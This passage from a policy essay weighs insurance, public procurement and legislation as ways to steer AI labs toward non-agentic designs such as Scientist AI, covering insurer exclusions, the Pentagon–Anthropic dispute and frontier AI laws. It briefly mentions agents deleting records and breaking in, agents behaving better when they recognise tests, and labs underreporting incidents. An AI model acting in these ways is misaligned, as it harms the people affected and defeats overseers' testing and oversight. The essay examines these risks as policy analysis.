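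Weil concedes that liability works badly if disasters come without earlier near misses. It also can't make a lab pay for the harm it does by pushing its rivals to race faster. Labs could reduce their payments by training agents to avoid the small incidents that attract penalties, or by reporting fewer of them, without making a catastrophe any less likely.

Weil would also require labs to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. That would stop a lab from relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying damages, if insurers were willing to sell enough cover.

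### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Many insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that they let an insurer refuse claims for injury, property damage, or defamation and similar harms arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further with an exclusion for any use of AI, which applies to several kinds of professional and management cover.

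These exclusions don't favour non-agentic systems over agents. Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A predictor that returns a probability arguably creates a response, so a hospital could lose cover by using one, just as it could by using an agent.

Sources differ on how widely insurers have adopted the exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted Verisk's wording or something broader. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026).

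Specialist insurers sell cover for what other insurers exclude. Armilla AI (2026) announced cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for an agent's wrong decisions and misuse of tools. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small American businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

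| Insurance | Main terms | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk's forms | Exclude harm from generative AI | Same as systems that only answer |
| Berkley's exclusion | Excludes any use of AI | Same as systems that only answer |
| Armilla | Covers up to $25 million | Covers agents, but refuses medical diagnostics and mental health |
| Cowbell | Covers defined "AI incidents" from 2027 | Written for businesses that use agents |

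Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the insurer Armilla won't cover AI diagnosis. This is a bad sign for Scientist AI, because diagnosis is one of the best uses for a system that only answers questions. Armilla does insure agents against wrong decisions and tool misuse, so it seems to care more about the cost of a mistake than about whether the AI or a person takes the final step.

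Autonomy matters more in cyber insurance. Ordinary policies are written for intrusions, so they may not cover the damage when an agent deletes records with valid credentials, as happened at PocketOS. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a payout is less likely when AI carries out changes than when it only writes text, and a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that since the Hugging Face attack, insurers have begun to distinguish supervised from fully autonomous systems, and that companies with poor oversight may face higher premiums or lose cover.

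That would make autonomy more expensive, but it is still unclear by how much. Reuters reports that insurers have few past claims to go on and find the risk hard to price. Businesses that use agents buy much of this cover, so its price would affect labs only if those customers demanded safer products. Munich Re insures companies that design models as well as those that use them, but Testudo, a newer specialist, planned to exclude developers at first.

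Insurers also fear that one fault could cause many losses at once. An executive at the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. If each of those claims reached Armilla's full limit, the total would be $250 billion, about 17 times last year's global cyber insurance market. In the 1950s, no insurer would offer unlimited cover for nuclear accidents, so Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A similar cap for AI would let labs keep building agents while paying for less of the harm.

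Insurers are likely to ask for better control of agents when they agree to cover losses. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that premiums will depend on permissions, monitoring and human approval. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10 million, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such arrangements would give customers a financial reason to use a guardrail and insurers a financial reason to care whether it worked. But insurers would have no reason to insist on a non-agentic guardrail unless ordinary monitors began to miss enough accidents to cost them money.

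## Whether government purchasing could favour non-agentic designs

Insurers care whether a guardrail works, regardless of whether the system behind it has goals. A government buying AI for its own agencies can be more selective, because it could write a specification that only a non-agentic system meets.

Governments also have better reason than most customers to pay for protection against rare disasters. In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, one company's use of an agent caused $120,000 a year in expected harm, of which the company bore 12 cents. A government is responsible for everyone in the country, so if it counted all their losses, it would pay up to $120,000 a year to remove the same risk.

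### An order for 5,000 cars

A government order can affect much more of a market than the government's own share. The order pays for engineering that no private customer would fund alone. Other buyers then see whether the product works, and the supplier may find it cheaper to make one version for everyone than a separate one for the government.

Air bags are the best-known American case of government purchasing supporting a safer design. Carmakers had long resisted rules that would have required air bags or other automatic protection. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the federal government, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with an air bag for the driver. The order covered fewer than one in 2,000 of the more than 10 million new cars Americans bought each year, but it gave Ford a buyer and put air bags into ordinary, inexpensive cars. By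 about 1990 Chrysler was fitting them as standard for drivers of its American-built cars.

The order accounts for little of the spread of air bags, because a mandate was on its way at the same time. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had scrapped an earlier restraint rule without adequate reasons. The next year the Department of Transportation told carmakers to phase in automatic restraints from the 1987 models, unless enough states passed seat-belt laws. Belts that fastened themselves also met the rule, and many makers chose those. Air bags became universal only after Congress specifically required them in 1991. The purchase probably helped to show that air bags were practical, but makers that had never had a government order installed them because of the law.

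An order for agents with guardrails would follow the air bag precedent fairly closely, since both add a safety feature to an existing product. Buying only non-agentic systems would be more like an agency giving up cars, which carmakers would have had little reason to follow.

### What the contract would have to say

A non-agentic requirement could be quite short. The difficulty is that a lab could satisfy most of it with a model it already sells.

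| Contract term | How the agency would check it | Could a lab's existing model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends no messages, places no orders and changes no records | Inspect what the software can reach | Yes, with its tools switched off |
| Each factual claim carries a probability that holds up in tests | Compare the probabilities with known outcomes | Perhaps, after some extra training |
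| A named official makes and records every decision | Audit the log | Yes, because this term binds the agency |
| No stage of training rewarded the model for the effects of its answers | Inspect the training records | Probably not |

Only the contract term about training would distinguish Scientist AI from a chatbot without tools, which Bengio and colleagues still count as agentic. To check that term, an agency would need the kind of access to training that labs have only begun to give outside evaluators, because it could not check by reading the system's answers.

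The term about probabilities also needs careful drafting. Suppose 15 per cent of applicants for a benefit turn out to be ineligible. A system that gives every application a 15 per cent chance of being ineligible is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better system might give 80 per cent of applications a 5 per cent chance and the rest a 55 per cent chance, and be just as well calibrated. The contract should therefore set a limit on a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and the first system scores about 0.13 and the second about 0.09.

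Such a contract would suit work where the agency wants a judgement and a person has to take responsibility for it. A health agency could ask how likely a drug is to prevent strokes in patients over 80, then check the answers against later trials. The system could estimate whether a benefits applicant meets each condition, and an official would decide and give reasons that the applicant can contest. Intelligence analysts already attach probabilities to many of their judgements, but they may wait years to learn whether they were right, and Bengio expects his design to be most cautious in subjects like geopolitics.

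A recorded human decision can also involve very little judgment. An official who has to sign off 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and will probably accept whatever the system suggests. The decisions would then be close to automated, even though the agency had officially bought a system that only makes predictions.

### What governments ask for now

The US Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies spend money, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025, one of which covers the use of "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies must ensure adequate human oversight, offer people remedies or appeals, and stop any use that falls short of the minimum requirements. Agencies can grant waivers, which they must report.

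*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI promptly and at reasonable cost. The Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists its concerns as competition, privacy, civil rights, performance monitoring and dependence on a single vendor. Neither memorandum appears to favour systems with less autonomy. The oversight rule comes closest, but an agency can meet it with an AI agent that a person can stop.

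On 6 March 2026, the GSA proposed a standard AI clause for its contracts that would have overridden the seller's own licence terms (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). A revised draft in June pulled back from a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal on 20 July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The June version is mainly about protecting government data, and a supplier would have much the same duties whether its language model took actions or only answered questions.

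Rules elsewhere cover more fully whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The European Union's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI call for suppliers to make human oversight possible. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels of impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only where another law permits it and an official would have had no discretion.

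The Canadian and German rules favour less autonomy for some decisions, but they apply to how an agency decides, not to what a supplier builds. A Canadian department could buy an agent to collect the documents, draft the assessment and write the letter, as long as an official decided the case. Still, a predictor would fit these rules without adjustment, and both governments already fund LawZero, so their agencies look like its most natural first customers.

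### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important government purchasing dispute of 2026 worked against non-agentic designs. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the main facts, which neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could neither monitor nor stop the Pentagon's use of the model.

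In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

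On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

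Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Two courts then disagreed about what had happened. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the announcement, and that several agencies were discussing or already using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

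A month later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion that the Pentagon had made under a different statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that they accepted the worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

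Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The statute covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks met that description. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the test is what the supplier does to the product's function, regardless of motive. A guardrail that blocks an agent's actions above a threshold the lab chose looks open to the same argument. If the agency set the threshold, the lab could reply that the product was doing what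 the buyer asked.

Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage developers from setting any safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This seems right for suppliers that depend on defence work. A predictor sold as only answering questions would be at less risk, since nobody would expect it to act. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's limits on a capable agent, not to less capable tools, and it could still buy a predictor for its analysts.

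The dispute is therefore poor evidence about demand for non-agentic systems, though much better evidence about what happens when safety terms conflict with military aims. A defence ministry is an unusual buyer, and a health agency might well choose differently. But the Pentagon was a large customer with an urgent interest in reliability, and it used its purchasing power to press a supplier to drop a restriction on autonomous weapons, then excluded it for refusing.

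### How much money a government could bring

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 13 hours at its latest quarterly pace. Total government spending on AI is hard to establish because agencies bought Claude through partner platforms and contractors built it into their own products.

Government purchasing can also affect what contractors buy. When the Pentagon excludes a supplier, it can tell other companies to stop using that supplier's models in defence work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that a contractor has to do so only when a contracting officer directs it in writing. Anthropic estimated in the California case that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars",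 though as the plaintiff it had reason to choose a high figure. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be about 4 per cent of Anthropic's current annualised revenue.

The payoff example gives a rough idea of how much public contracts would have to bring in. In that example, labs could begin to give up agents together once each earned an extra 2 from public contracts and expected to pay 4 for accidents. If the 10 that a lab earned from agents stands for Anthropic's revenue, an extra 2 is about $13.6 billion a year, more than 130 times the Pentagon agreement. If labs paid nothing for accidents, each would need an extra 7 from contracts, or nearly $48 billion a year.

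| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement with Anthropic, at most | $0.1 billion |
| Anthropic's possible loss from exclusion, if "multiple billions" means three | $3 billion |
| Contracts needed per lab if each expects to pay 4 for accidents | $13.6 billion |
| Contracts needed per lab if each expects to pay nothing | $48 billion |

The scaling is crude because the payoffs in the example are profits and the figures here are revenue, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The US government spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on all its information technology, so paying one lab even the smaller sum would take about an eighth of that budget.

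Anthropic's conduct supports the same conclusion. It kept both restrictions even though it faced losing federal business and customers among defence contractors. Lin's injunction in March limited the damage, and the company's revenue kept growing quickly. If a threat that severe did not make a lab change two clauses, an ordinary contract for a non-agentic system is unlikely to make one give up agents.

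The same money would matter far more to a small supplier. A $100 million annual contract would bring LawZero nearly three times as much each year as donors had given it in total by August 2025, and its sales would not depend on beating agents in the wider market. But LawZero would still have to win the contract. Unless the specification covered how the supplier trained the system, a lab could bid with an existing model that had its tools switched off, probably at a lower price.

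## What regulation would have to require

Public contracts are too small to make a lab give up its agents, so a government that wanted this would have to pass a law. As defined earlier, a rule is a mandate only if it stops a company from selling its agent unchanged to anyone who wants it. Several kinds of rule could do that, but most would leave a lab with an easier way to comply than building Scientist AI.

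### A ban, a licence or a compulsory guardrail

Lawmakers could ban systems that exceed some level of both capability and autonomy. If they set the limit above today's agents, labs would lose only future products. If they set it lower, a lab could make its agent ask for approval every few steps, or sell its best model as a chatbot without tools and build agents on weaker ones. That chatbot would still be agentic by Bengio's standard. A ban could end the sale of powerful agents without getting any lab to adopt Scientist AI, unless it also banned training that rewards a model for the effects of its answers.

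A licence would put the burden of proof on the lab. Before training or releasing a system, the lab would have to give a regulator a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to submit safety cases.

The effect of regulation would depend on how much proof the regulator required. If it required 95 per cent confidence that an agent takes a seriously harmful action less than once in a million actions, the lab would need about 3 million realistic test actions without a failure. For once in a billion, it would need about 3 billion. No number of tests would be enough if the agent behaved better whenever it recognised a test. A Predictor's safety case would rest mainly on how its developers trained it, so a strict regulator might prefer a Predictor, but only if the regulator accepted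 the assumptions behind the safety proofs.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that case-by-case approval can work. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (reported in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). If they are right, labs would get licences mostly by writing persuasive documents.

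A law could also require every agent to run under an independent guardrail. Labs would argue about what "independent" means. A lab could use another of its own models if the guardrail only had to be a separate model, and OpenAI and Anthropic could check each other's agents if it had to come from a separate supplier. Either rule would create customers for guardrails, and LawZero could compete for them, but only a rule about how guardrails are trained would give LawZero a clear advantage.

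| Rule | Easiest way for a lab to comply | What would point it to Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a level of capability and autonomy | Sell weaker agents, and its best model without tools | A ban on training that rewards a model for the effects of its answers |
| Licence that depends on a safety case | Test and monitor its present agents more thoroughly | A standard of proof that testing cannot meet |
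| Compulsory independent guardrail | Use another model of its own, or a rival's | A requirement that the guardrail's training gave it no goals |

### The laws already passed

None of the main frontier AI laws restricts a system because it acts on its own. They mostly apply to companies that are large or use a lot of computing power, and require them to document and report risks.

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, including technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Makers of such models must also test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can add other models to this class based on criteria that include their autonomy and access to tools. An agent could therefore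 face more requirements than a predictor of the same size, but its maker could still sell it.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The law addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One cause included in the definition is a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Developers must explain how they manage that risk, but they don't have to remove the model's autonomy.

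New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such bar. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups the New York and California laws with Illinois SB 315 as transparency measures that Anthropic supported.

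California added SB 813 in September 2026. It sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but doesn't require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

These laws give labs almost no reason to prefer a non-agentic design. If OpenAI trained a Predictor at frontier scale, it would have much the same duties as if it had trained an agent. LawZero would escape California's strictest duties, but only because its revenue is small.

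### Bills before Congress

The most detailed bipartisan federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would make large developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight, so it treats autonomy much as California does.

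The draft's fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A year of daily fines for one violation would cost Anthropic roughly half of 1 per cent of its annual revenue. The audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. During those three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

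A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

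Sanders and Casar's bill would be a mandate, but it would probably ban Scientist AI too. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the ban covers any system whose capabilities match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Bengio wants Scientist AI to reach that level. The ban also covers systems that can "plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity. A predictor might help someone plan this, but it could not carry it out. If lawmakers kept only this second criterion, the bill would come close to separating agents from Scientist AI.

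### What the companies have asked for

AI labs have been asking for binding rules for several years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict any project above a certain capability or computing threshold. In November 2024, Amodei said that testing had to become mandatory because nothing ensured that companies followed their own safety plans, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024).

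In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for such a law. It would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Outside testers would check models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could block a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

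OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. It also asked for evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI also backed some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. It attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, though its agents' break-ins had also made opposition harder to defend.

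On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI, proposing five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists them as risk assessments before training or internal use, mandatory outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and capability thresholds that a lab could cross only if its safety had also improved. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.

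A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the proposal for capability limits described above. They want all labs to adopt the same limits so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Unlike the company's September post, the essay doesn't call for a law, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it gives governments no specific role. Around the same time, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article.

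Tests for loss of control would be harder for an agent to pass than for a predictor, and a regulator could block an agent that failed. But a lab could still sell agents that passed. Amodei also rejects stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

His speed limit on recursive self-improvement comes closest to a rule about autonomy. For 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Researchers could keep using their older agents, so the lab would lose only the new model's advantage over them during the wait. Customers could buy the new agent in the meantime. The safety exemption would help Scientist AI a little, because its intended uses include safety research, but it would help a lab's own agents just as much.

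Amodei's wait would be longer than the delay his company chose for itself, which was at least six weeks before pre-training its next model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The two delays cover different activities, but the comparison fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

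Anthropic's lobbying has been much more cautious than the essay. In October, Reuters relayed a Politico report that the company had quietly given lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that none of this year's incidents caused harm on that scale, so to stop a model after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, an official would have had to argue that the next one would be far worse.

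The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei's November essay says states should mostly be free to go further. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, initially called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. After the essay, he wrote that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that the company should answer for its actions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that risk reports and audits would have much effect, because a lab could write one version for the law and another for itself. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publicly supporting a bill that contains Amodei's five principles.

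### The president and the calendar

President Trump said of superintelligence at the UN General Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". His administration has relied on voluntary arrangements, including the September accord and a June executive order under which developers can share models with the government before release. It does intervene in particular cases. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

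David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Amodei's principles would apply only to frontier companies, which addresses much of this objection. But an exempt small company could still build a dangerous agent on a model that anyone can download.

Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterms make safety legislation more likely, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Unless he changes his mind or accepts a rule as part of a larger bill, a federal mandate probably has to wait until his term ends in January 2029. In June, Amodei expected AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years. If he is even roughly right, labs will choose how to build it before a federal mandate exists. Bengio's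 doubt that sufficient regulation will come in time therefore seems justified for the United States, whatever the companies ask for.

### What the ozone treaty suggests

Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe alternative would make governments more willing to agree on limits. In the payoff example, a lab that expected to lose only 1 to accidents opposed a ban because it would reduce the lab's payoff from 9 to 8. If better predictors raised the payoff under a ban to 9.5, the lab would support one. Better predictors would also reduce the loss to a country that acted alone. If they raised the payoff of a lab without agents against a foreign rival from 3 to 7, a national ban would reduce the lab's payoff by 2 instead of 6.

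The best-known test of this idea is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. In 1975, DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Amodei has made a similar promise, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

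The replacement of CFCs in spray cans supports the hope that companies will switch to a safer alternative without a mandate. Butane and simple pumps already worked and cost little, so some companies gave up CFCs before the United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. Chemists knew of promising compounds, above all HFC-134a, but nobody had a commercial process for making it, and manufacturers expected it to cost several times as much as CFCs. DuPont searched for substitutes in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1981, when the threat of further regulation receded.

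DuPont changed its position in 1986, after British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica and while governments were negotiating. It supported international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The treaty followed in September 1987 and required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still refused to stop production. Later that month, after a NASA-organised scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The first commercial plants for HFC-134a opened around 1990, and governments then agreed to end CFC production.

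For refrigeration, the treaty came before the substitute was on sale. The prospect of a substitute made agreement easier, as Bengio and colleagues would expect, but the prospect of regulation also led DuPont to resume developing one. Like HFC-134a around 1980, Scientist AI is now a promising idea that no large producer has a strong reason to finish developing. A law taking effect several years from now might give labs that reason, even if nobody has built a frontier-scale Predictor when it passes.

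An AI treaty would be harder to reach than the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, while AI companies expect most of their growth to come from agents. Inspectors could identify a CFC by its chemical formula, but autonomy is a matter of degree. The Protocol also protected companies in member countries from foreign rivals by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, and software would be much harder to stop at a border.

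Customers also lost very little when CFCs disappeared, because a refrigerator with HFC-134a still kept food cold. A non-agentic predictor would not replace an agent in that way. The agent that Bengio wants to build on the Predictor is a closer counterpart to the HFC-134a refrigerator. If governments followed the ozone precedent, they would be more likely to phase out a way of training agents than agents themselves.
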